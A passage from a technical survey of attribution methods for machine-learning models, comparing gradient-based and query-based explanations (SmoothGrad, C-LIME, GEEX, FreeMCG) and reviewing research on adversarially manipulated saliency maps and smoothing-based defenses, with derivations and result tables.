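Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon] = b\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \varepsilon^\top]\, w$. The noise has mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2 I$, so

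$$w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x + \varepsilon)\, \varepsilon \big]$$

A feature gets a positive weight if the output tends to be higher when the noise has raised that feature.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over the same noisy copies. In one dimension, the Gaussian density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(\varepsilon) = -(\varepsilon/\sigma^2)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)$, so integration by parts moves the derivative from the model to the density:

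$$\int f'(x + \varepsilon)\, \varphi(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = -\int f(x + \varepsilon)\, \varphi'(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \int f(x + \varepsilon)\, \varepsilon \, \varphi(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

Doing this for each feature gives an identity that statisticians call Stein's lemma:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla f(x + \varepsilon) \big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x + \varepsilon)\, \varepsilon \big]$$

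The left side is SmoothGrad and the right side is C-LIME, so the two have the same expected value.

### A step function breaks the equality

Agarwal and colleagues state the result for any function, and the lemma they cite requires only that the derivative exist almost everywhere and have a finite average, which is too weak. Let $f(x) = 1$ when $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise, and explain the input $x = 0.5$ with noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation 0.5. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the averaged derivatives give 0. For the query estimate, $f$ returns 1 for noisy copies with $\varepsilon > -0.5$ and 0 for the others. The average of output times noise is 0.121, and dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives 0.484.

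The missing 0.484 is the size of the jump, 1, times the density of the noise at the jump, a term that ordinary integration by parts leaves out. The equality holds when $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, as ReLU networks are, but continuity alone isn't enough, as Cantor's staircase shows. It fails for trees because their outputs jump.

The query side still has a clear meaning when the equality fails. For any bounded $f$, it is the exact gradient of the blurred model

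$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x + \varepsilon) \big]$$

Blurring the step produces a smooth S-shaped curve with a slope of 0.484 at 0.5. Blurring also gives informative scores for a tree-based credit model, where SmoothGrad returns only zeros. For tree models, then, the choice between perturbation and gradient methods determines whether there is any explanation. Galinkin takes the result of Agarwal and colleagues to suggest that, on average, the distinction between the two kinds of method isn't meaningful.

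### Stability and sample size

Agarwal and colleagues also give a robustness guarantee. They state that if the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $G$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the expected scores by at most $Gr/(2\sigma)$, however many features there are. This constant is too small. The function $|x|$ has $G = 1$, but its averaged gradient changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ around zero, more than the $0.5/\sigma$ the bound allows. The proof loses a factor of two when it bounds the difference between two averages, and restoring it gives $Gr/\sigma$. It is still true that more noise makes the scores steadier and a steeper model makes them less steady.

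This guarantee doesn't cover a tree, because its output jumps, but the tree's query-based scores are stable too. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the gradient of the blurred model changes by less than $0.5/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance.

These bounds concern expected scores, and real explanations use finite samples. To come within $t$ of the expected scores with probability $1 - \delta$, SmoothGrad needs on the order of

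$$\left( \frac{G}{t} \right)^2 \ln \frac{d}{\delta}$$

gradients, where $d$ is the number of features. The bound for C-LIME has an extra factor of $d$ and grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^4$ when the noise shrinks. Doubling the number of features thus barely affects SmoothGrad but more than doubles the bound for C-LIME.

In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds suggest. Agarwal and colleagues trained small neural networks on simulated data, the finances of 10,503 Polish companies, and 12,330 online shopping sessions. No dataset had more than 15 features, and they discarded the categorical ones. With $\sigma = 1$, SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly matched after about 100 samples. To test robustness, they recorded the largest difference between each input's explanation and those of ten random neighbors, a much gentler test than a change designed to mislead. The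 difference approached zero for both methods, but SmoothGrad leveled off sooner, at about 200 samples, and at a lower value. Smaller noise also made the scores settle faster, contrary to the bound, which they suspect is due to their worst-case analysis.

### GEEX: integrated gradients without gradients

The blurred gradient inherits a weakness of the ordinary one, because it can still be close to zero where the model is saturated. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, deal with this as IG does, by adding up slopes along the line from a baseline $x'$ to the input. Their method is called GEEX, for gradient-estimation-based explanation. A direct version would stop at many points on the line and estimate a full gradient at each. GEEX instead draws a random position $\alpha_k$ on the line and random noise $\varepsilon_k$ for every query, and averages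 everything at once:

$$\mathrm{GEEX}_i(x) = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big( x' + \alpha_k (x - x') + \varepsilon_k \big) \, \frac{\varepsilon_{k,i}}{\sigma^2}$$

Neighboring points on the line have similar gradients, so queries at one point also improve the estimates at nearby points. GEEX also uses noise in mirrored pairs, $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, which cancels some of the random error. In the step example, 100 independent queries give an estimate of 0.484 with a standard error of 0.15, while 50 mirrored pairs reduce the standard error to 0.11.

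Cai and Wunder claim that GEEX satisfies completeness, meaning that with enough samples the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This is only approximately true, because their proof drops a remainder that doesn't vanish while the noise scale stays fixed. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in the blurred model. For $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ with input $(5, 1)$, baseline $(0, 0)$ and $\sigma = 1$, the scores converge to 210 and 42, which add up to 252, while $f(x) - f(x')$ is 216.

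Their proofs also assume a differentiable model, but the corrected version doesn't need one. For the credit tree that approves an applicant when $x_1 > 0.3$ and $x_2 > 0.6$, GEEX with $\sigma = 0.1$ converges to about 0.02 for $x_1$ and 0.98 for $x_2$. These values are close to the 0 and 1 from Generalized Integrated Gradients, which requires access to every threshold in the tree.

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX on image classifiers with 5,000 queries per explanation. They deleted pixels from the highest score down and measured the average fractional drop in the model's confidence, so a higher number is better. One rival was RISE, a query method that hides random soft-edged parts of the image. Another was the estimated gradient at the input itself, with no path. In these results, each deleted pixel takes its baseline value:

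| Method | Access | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 |
| IG | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| Estimated gradient | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

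On the two sets of small images, SmoothGrad and the estimated gradient score almost the same, as expected from Stein's lemma. GEEX slightly beats IG there, which Cai and Wunder attribute to its denser sampling of the line. On photographs, GEEX beats the other query methods but falls well behind IG. That gap narrows to 0.01 (0.906 against 0.916) when random values replace the deleted pixels, so its size depends partly on the test.

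The number of inputs explains much of this pattern. For a linear model with $d$ inputs, the error of a gradient estimated from $m$ mirrored pairs is typically $\sqrt{(d+1)/m}$ times as long as the gradient. With 2,500 pairs, this ratio is about 0.56 for a 28 by 28 image of a digit. It is more than 10 for a 299 by 299 color photograph with independent noise on every input value, so the estimate is mostly noise.

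For photographs, GEEX blurs the noise so that neighboring pixels change together. This reduces the random error, but it also changes what the method estimates. When the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, the average of output times noise equals $\Sigma$ times the averaged gradient. Unless a method divides by $\Sigma$, each pixel's score mixes in its neighbors' gradients. Cai and Wunder accept this as a trade-off between usefulness and correctness, and recommend blurring only for inputs with many features. They didn't test whether the explanations could be manipulated.

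### FreeMCG: samples that look like real images

Gaussian noise also sends queries to unrealistic inputs, since a photograph covered in speckle is not something a classifier normally meets. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, use a diffusion model to keep the samples realistic. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and people mostly use it to generate new ones. Their method, FreeMCG, works as follows:

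1. Add noise to the image many times, at several strengths.
2. Have the diffusion model estimate the clean image behind each noisy copy in a single step. The results, called particles, are plausible variations on the original.
3. Query the classifier on every particle.
4. Measure how each pixel varies together with the classifier's outputs across the particles.

If $x^{(k)}$ are the $K$ particles, $\bar x$ is their mean, $\bar f$ is the mean of the classifier's raw class scores, $p$ is its vector of class probabilities for the original image, and $e_c$ is a vector with a 1 for the class to explain and 0 elsewhere, the score vector is

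$$g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( x^{(k)} - \bar x \big) \big( f(x^{(k)}) - \bar f \big)^\top (e_c - p)$$

The last factor rewards changes that raise class $c$ and penalizes those that raise its rivals. It also requires outputs for every class, so FreeMCG can't be used with a service that returns only the winning label.

The idea comes from ensemble Kalman methods, which replace derivatives with differences within an ensemble (Kovachki and Stuart, 2018, *Ensemble Kalman Inversion*). Kim and colleagues prove that $g$ approximates $C \, \nabla \log p_c(x)$, where $C$ is the covariance of the particles and $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. If the particles lie on a locally flat data manifold, multiplying by $C$ removes the gradient components that point off it. The proof requires bounded second derivatives, which the ReLU network in their experiments lacks because its slope jumps at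 every kink. The error bound is also useful only if the particles are close together, but some come from copies that are 70 percent of the way through the noising process.

Leaving $C$ in the result makes the explanation less faithful to the model. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, and the two features have equal variance across the particles and a correlation of 0.9. The gradient is $(1, 0)$, but $C \nabla f$ is proportional to $(1, 0.9)$, so $x_2$ gets nearly as much credit as $x_1$ even though it doesn't affect the output. The map is also a weighted sum of differences between generated images, so it can't show a pattern that the diffusion model never varies.

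To compute attributions, Kim and colleagues used 100 particles at each of seven noise levels, which required 700 queries to the classifier and 700 runs of the diffusion model. They compared methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier by removing pixels in order of score and measuring how quickly its accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster with FreeMCG than with the plain gradient, gradient × input or IG, but more slowly than with methods such as SHAP and RISE, which have a natural advantage in this test because they also work by removing parts of the image.

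Kim and colleagues also measured how much the attributions changed under minor perturbations of the input. The average change was 0.40 for FreeMCG, 0.68 for RISE, 1.09 for the plain gradient, 1.32 for IG and 9.11 for SHAP. They cite the vulnerability of gradients to attack as a reason for their method, but this test did not include perturbations designed to defeat FreeMCG. Part of the stability may come from the diffusion model, which can remove a small change from the image before the classifier receives it.

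Kim and colleagues also tested whether following the estimated direction changes the classifier's output. They followed it step by step to create counterfactuals, which are altered images that the classifier should assign to a different class. In their 2024 preprint, this succeeded for 51.5 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 85.8 and 61.7 percent for two methods that use true gradients. People saw more meaningful change in the FreeMCG images, and Kim and colleagues argue that the other methods often fool the classifier with changes nobody would notice. But an explanation of the classifier should arguably include such changes if the classifier responds to them.

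The same uncertainty affects one of their more striking findings. When FreeMCG edited chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts to look normal, the ribs became more distinct, and the researchers concluded that the classifier associates visible ribs with healthy hearts. They may be right, but they trained the diffusion model on the same collection of X-rays, so it could have learned the association itself and passed it on through $C$.

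*Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) guides a variant of IG with gradient estimates from simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. This technique shifts all features at once in random directions and needs only two queries per estimate, however many features there are. Using so few queries makes each estimate noisy.

### The price of working from queries

Computing an exact gradient takes only a few times as long as a single query, whatever the number of features. Estimates from queries usually need many more evaluations:

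| Method | Evaluations per explanation | What each one requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | A gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Up to about 50 | A gradient |
| IG | 20 to 300 | A gradient |
| C-LIME | About 100 to nearly match SmoothGrad, with at most 15 features | One output |
| GEEX | 5,000 | One output |
| FreeMCG | 700 | All class outputs and a run of a diffusion model |

Cai and Wunder note that a user can run the queries in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the fees a commercial service may charge per query.

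The user also has to choose the noise scale, and for a model with jumps this choice can determine the answer. These are the exact slopes of the blurred credit tree for the approved applicant at $(1, 1)$, with no sampling error:

| Noise scale $\sigma$ | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.443 |
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.279 |

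At $\sigma = 0.25$, the second feature looks about fifteen times as important as the first, but at $\sigma = 1$ only 1.4 times as important. The tree is the same in every row, but the estimates differ because each describes how approval would respond if the applicant's features varied by roughly that row's $\sigma$. A lender could justify a choice of $\sigma$ by how much incomes or credit histories really vary, but the tree's output gives no basis for choosing one. Cai and Wunder used 1.0 for digits and clothing and 0.3 for photographs, based on how the pixel values were distributed.

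Adding noise makes sense only for features that can change gradually, which excludes yes/no answers and token IDs. Query-based gradients work with almost any kind of model but, unlike LIME and Shapley values, not with every kind of input.

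## A small change to an image that replaces its explanation

A gradient explanation can also mislead when the user can compute the model's gradients. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed a photograph of a dog so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice. The network still gave it the same label, but the explanation looked like the one for a photograph of a cat. They changed another image so that its explanation showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

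### What researchers knew before

Two years earlier, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had shown that small changes to an image could change its explanation without changing its predicted label. They worried about a doctor who uses an explanation map to decide where to take a biopsy, because a correct diagnosis would give the doctor no sign that the map was wrong.

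They tested the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, on 512 ImageNet photographs. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 intensity levels, on average less than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That figure overstates the visible change, because random changes mostly left the overall shape of the map intact. Deliberate changes moved the highlighted area. In one case the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. IG was the hardest method to manipulate.

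This earlier work did have a target, the cloud, so Dombrowski and colleagues are not quite fair in describing it as untargeted. They went further by reproducing an entire map of their choice. Sarpong and Commey call such manipulation well documented in their 2026 survey.

### The 2019 experiment

For each trial, Dombrowski and colleagues drew two ImageNet photographs at random and altered one until its explanation resembled the other's. The alteration had to be hard to see and leave the network's output nearly constant. They had full access to the network, unlike an outsider who submits images to a commercial service.

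They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods, using VGG-16, a convolutional network with ReLU activations. The methods were the gradient, gradient × input, IG, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution. LRP divides the output score among the units of the layer below and repeats this down to the pixels. Pattern attribution works like ordinary backpropagation, except that it first multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from data.

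Every altered image kept its original label. The distance between the vectors of class probabilities before and after the change was typically about 0.001. Correlation, mean squared error and an index of structural similarity all showed that the new explanation maps closely resembled their targets and the altered images closely resembled the originals.

They got comparable results for the gradient on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121) and also manipulated LRP maps on CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images. The problem therefore extends beyond one architecture and beyond methods that use true derivatives. They did not test LIME or Shapley values, so their results don't show whether query-based explanations would have resisted manipulation better.

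### Why a small step can turn the gradient

A gradient explanation needs a first derivative to exist, but its stability depends on the second derivative. For a smooth model $f$ and a small change $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H \delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear model $H$ is zero, so every input has the same gradient and nobody can manipulate it by changing the input.

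Ghorbani and colleagues used this approximation to argue that explanations become more fragile as the number of features grows. Their simplest example is $f(x) = g(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum followed by a curved function $g$. The relative change in each score is

$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)} \; w^\top \delta$$

If $d$ features have equal weights of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and each one rises by $\epsilon$, then $w^\top \delta = \epsilon \sqrt{d}$. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, which lets many invisible changes add up to a large one. This fits their finding that CIFAR-10 images were harder to manipulate than ImageNet images.

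This example doesn't show how the relative importance of the pixels can change, because all of its scores change by the same factor. In this model, the change to the image that most affects the gradient also most affects the output. Real networks have many units that bend in different directions, so the gradient can change direction while the output stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that most changed the explanation was roughly at right angles to the one that most changed the prediction.

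A ReLU network has no useful Hessian because its second derivatives are zero within each linear piece and don't exist at the kinks between pieces, where the gradient jumps. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 at both $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$, but its gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ at the first point to $(0, 1)$ at the second.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain such jumps geometrically. The inputs that share a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns while the output stays the same, the surface must bend. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the inputs whose output is 1 form two straight edges that meet at a sharp corner.

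To round off the corners, they replace ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ gives a close copy of ReLU, and a small $\beta$ gives a gentler bend. The slope is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, and the second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. Moving $z$ from −0.1 to 0.1 can therefore change the slope by at most $0.2 \times \beta/4$:

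| Activation | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0.1 | Change | Upper limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.5 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 5 |
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |

### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues extend this argument to whole networks. They divide the gradient by its length, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged, and call the result $n(x)$. For two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface of equal output, they prove that

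$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C \, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface from $p$ to $p_0$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature nearby. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and on how small the gradient's norm can get in that region.

The proof starts by differentiating a softplus network twice. Each resulting term contains one second derivative of softplus, which contributes a factor of $\beta$, multiplied by weights and by slopes that are at most 1. The Hessian is therefore no larger than $\beta$ times a constant. The surface's curvature depends on the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so it has a similar limit as long as the gradient doesn't get too short. Adding up the gradient's changes in direction along the path gives the bound.

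In the softplus version of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the largest curvature is about $0.71\beta$. The points $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$ are about 0.014 apart, so $n$ can change by at most about $0.01\beta$ between them. With $\beta = 1$, the gradient moves only from $(0.5025, 0.4975)$ to $(0.4975, 0.5025)$.

For a deep network the bound is much less informative, because $C$ is the product of the sizes of the weights in every layer and can be very large. The bound is also not strictly proportional to $\beta$, since changing $\beta$ also changes how short the gradient can get. Two nearly identical images may also be far apart along a strongly curved surface, which Dombrowski and colleagues consider another reason explanations are vulnerable. The first step of their proof avoids this last difficulty, because a limit on the Hessian also limits how much the raw gradient can change over an ordinary straight-line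 distance.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) later developed the link between smooth decision surfaces and stable attributions, using a local version of the Lipschitz condition.

### Smoothing the explanation

The bound suggests a defense called $\beta$-smoothing. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the user computes the explanation from a copy with the same weights and softplus in place of ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well. When they lowered $\beta$ for manipulated images, the explanations moved back toward those of the original images. This worked for all six methods, although the theory covers only the gradient. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

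They prove a connection between the two defenses for a network with a single layer, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$. Its gradient is $w$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Averaged over noisy inputs, the gradient is therefore $w$ times the probability that the unit is on. If the noise along $w$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the normal one, this probability is exactly the slope of a softplus function:

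$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top (x - \varepsilon))\big] = \nabla\, \mathrm{softplus}_{\beta / \|w\|}(w^\top x)$$

The matching normal distribution has a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ means more noise. The match is approximate because SmoothGrad normally uses Gaussian noise. The proof also doesn't extend to deeper networks, where softplus smooths every layer but SmoothGrad adds noise only to the input. In practice, softplus and SmoothGrad still produced similar-looking maps. The corrected stability bound for SmoothGrad from the previous section holds for any number of layers.

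The main practical advantage of β-smoothing is that it needs less computation than SmoothGrad. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50 copies.

A manipulator who knows about the defense can target the smoothed explanation directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on 100 images, with $\beta = 0.8$ for β-smoothing and 10 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. The manipulated maps usually resembled their targets less closely than they did without smoothing, and the changes to the images were about as visible, or more so. The two defenses performed about equally well on the gradient and LRP, and β-smoothing also helped with the other four explanation methods.

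This is good evidence that smoothing makes manipulation harder, but for most methods, the search for a manipulation ran for fewer steps against the β-smoothed explanation than against the original. A longer search might have come closer to the target. Ruling out manipulation by any small change requires a formal guarantee, which certified explanations provide. Smoothing is also a weak defense against someone who can alter the model itself.

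### The smoothed network is not the deployed one

β-smoothing leaves the model unchanged, which Dombrowski and colleagues present as an advantage, but the explanation then comes from a different function than the prediction. At $(1, 0.99)$, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is 1, while its softplus version with $\beta = 1$ gives 1.69. At $(2, 0)$, a small change in $x_2$ has no effect on the original function, but the smoothed gradient gives $x_2$ a score of 0.12 and $x_1$ a score of 0.88. In a real classifier, such differences can build up over many layers, and researchers have since measured how much accuracy a network loses when they replace its activation functions.

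More smoothing increases the difference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope of every softplus unit approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the input. A network made only of weighted sums and softplus units then has the same gradient for every image, so the explanation is perfectly stable but worthless. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that at small $\beta$ their gradient maps began to resemble those of guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. This resemblance is a mild concern because guided backpropagation can produce much the same map from random weights.

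There is also a case for leaving the plain gradient alone. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that it correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after a manipulation. The two maps differ only if the network itself behaves differently at the two inputs, which an engineer looking for faults would want to know. But the doctor deciding on a biopsy wants to know which part of the image matters for this scan and for others that look just like it, and the slope at a single point is a poor guide to that.

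### How much faithfulness does smoothing cost?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model therefore has robust explanations without further changes. For other models, blending the model's behavior over nearby inputs makes explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

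Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured a similar trade-off, although they studied stability under changes in training rather than manipulated images. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the networks' explanations of the same test images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two networks' 500 highest-scoring pixels was 0.061 with plain gradients and 0.122 with SmoothGrad. But more noise also moved the SmoothGrad maps further from the plain gradient.

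They also derive an upper bound on that distance, proportional to $\sigma$. The bound requires a smooth activation function. A ReLU has a slope of 1 just above its kink, but even slight noise can bring the average slope down to about one half, so the distance doesn't shrink to zero with $\sigma$.

The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the definition of faithfulness. Ye and Farnia define it as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so any method that changes the map must lose some. Other definitions make smoothing look better:

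- Yeh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), consider an explanation's worst error over small changes to the input. They show that this error must be large if the explanation changes much faster than the model does.
- *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its smoothing method slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations by traditional measures but greatly raised it by measures that allow for small changes to the input.
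- *Saliency strikes back* (2023) reports that filtering fine detail out of gradient maps consistently improved their measured faithfulness.

These results are compatible with the trade-off, since being faithful to the model's slope at one point is different from being faithful to its behavior around that point. Users rarely get an explicit choice between the two. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), designers almost never optimize an explanation directly for a desired balance of properties.

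### Training a smoother network

Developers can avoid the mismatch by using softplus in the deployed network from the start. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, compared this with smoothing the explanation afterwards. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the real network and those of its smoothed stand-in, added up over the training data. Since the stand-in is usually only implicit, they estimate the gap from the change in the map's average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainier maps. The values in the table are multiplied by 10,000:

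| Network | Explanation | Average frequency | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | Gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design, trained with softplus ($\beta = 0.9$) | Gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Same design, trained with softplus ($\beta = 0.9$) | SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 0.263 | 0 |
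| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer | Gradient | 0.222 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The plain gradient of the softplus network was smoother than SmoothGrad on the ReLU network, and it described the network that made the predictions. SmoothGrad also made little difference on the vision transformer, and Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this more to the transformer's architecture than to its smooth activation function.

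Their estimate of the gap is crude because it ignores position, so a method that moved the whole map to another part of the image would have an estimated gap of zero. The result for the softplus network's plain gradient doesn't depend on this estimate, because there is no stand-in and the gap is zero by definition. The smooth networks typically converged more slowly than the ReLU networks.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how grainy the explanations were rather than how well they resisted manipulation. Still, the curvature bound applies directly to a deployed softplus network, whereas with β-smoothing it applies only to the copy of the network that produces the explanation.

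## Six ways to steady a network's gradients, compared on the same networks

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared training with softplus to five other ways of steadying a network's gradients, one of which requires only a larger learning rate. Their main experiments used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each image into 16-by-16-pixel patches. They trained both from scratch on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

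### How far an explanation turns

To score a network, they searched for the small change $\delta$ to each image that turned its explanation furthest:

$$R = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left( \left\| \frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|} - \frac{e(x + \delta)}{\|e(x + \delta)\|} \right\| - \gamma \, \| l(x) - l(x + \delta) \| \right)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the attribution and $l(x)$ lists the logarithms of the class probabilities. As in the curvature bound, only the attribution's direction matters. This suits explanation maps, which software usually rescales before displaying. If the attribution turns by an angle $\alpha$, the first term equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$. The second term penalizes changes to the network's output. If we ignore this penalty, a score of 0.10 corresponds to a turn of about 6 degrees, 0.61 to about 35 degrees, and 1.41 to a right angle.

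The attribution is the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability, not of its raw score. A ReLU network's raw scores have no curvature between kinks, but its log-probabilities do, because the function that turns scores into probabilities is smooth. This let the researchers test ReLU networks without temporarily changing their activation functions. But this curvature doesn't reflect the kinks, so the search may miss some of the most damaging changes.

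### Six methods on two networks

Two of the methods replace ReLU with a smoother function. The ResNet used softplus with $\beta = 1$, either from the start of training or only after training had finished. The transformer used GELU, a smooth function close to ReLU. Vision transformers normally use GELU, so the researchers put ReLU in all their other transformers for comparison.

The explicit curvature penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the squared length of the input gradient. Despite its name, it penalizes steepness, though this also reduces curvature.

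Adversarial training slightly alters each training image to increase the loss as much as possible, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly too. Sharpness-aware minimization similarly finds, at each step, the small change to the weights that most increases the loss, then updates the network to reduce the loss at those changed weights. This favors flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly affect it.

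The last method is ordinary training with a large learning rate, which makes each update change the weights more. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the highest rates at which training remained useful, close to the point where it becomes unstable. For the ResNet, they raised the rate from 0.005 to 0.5.

| Method | Training cost | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
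|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | Standard | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | Standard | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | About 4 times standard | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | Extra forward and backward pass | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | Extra forward and backward pass | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
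| Large learning rate | Standard | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

For the ResNet, the large learning rate nearly matched the explicit penalty's accuracy and sensitivity with about a quarter of the compute. The transformer had less room for improvement because its explanations turned by only about 6 degrees without any treatment.

The sensitivity of 0.00 is misleading because the network no longer recognizes the images, so its stable explanations explain nothing. Its accuracy of 10 percent is no better than guessing among Imagenette's ten classes. The weights had adapted to ReLU, which outputs 0 for an input of 0, whereas softplus with $\beta = 1$ outputs 0.69. Such differences build up over the layers of a ResNet-50. β-smoothing uses the softplus copy only for explanations, so a user might never notice that it had stopped working.

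Mehrpanah and colleagues add up each method's ranks for accuracy, sensitivity, computation and number of settings to tune, and the large learning rate comes first. Smooth activation after training also ranks above no treatment in this total, even though it reduces the ResNet's accuracy to chance, so the separate columns are a better guide.

### What the scores leave uncertain

The scores vary widely between images. Over 500 images, the standard deviation was 0.54 for the untreated ResNet and 0.24 for the one with the large learning rate, more than twice its mean. Most of the second network's explanations must therefore have barely turned, while a few turned a great deal. Those few matter to a user worried about manipulation. The drop in the mean from 0.61 to 0.10 is far too large to come from the choice of images, but the difference between 0.10 and 0.11 is negligible. Neither comparison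 measures how much retraining the networks would change the scores.

The search probably also missed the true worst case. When Mehrpanah and colleagues applied random changes instead, the ResNet with the large learning rate scored 0.15, above its worst-case score of 0.10. For changes of the same size, the worst case must score at least as high as the average, so either the random changes were larger or the search, which took only ten steps, stopped too early. The scores in the table are therefore best treated as lower limits. The gap between networks was also smaller under random changes, where the untreated ResNet scored 0.23 and four of the treated ones scored 0.15.

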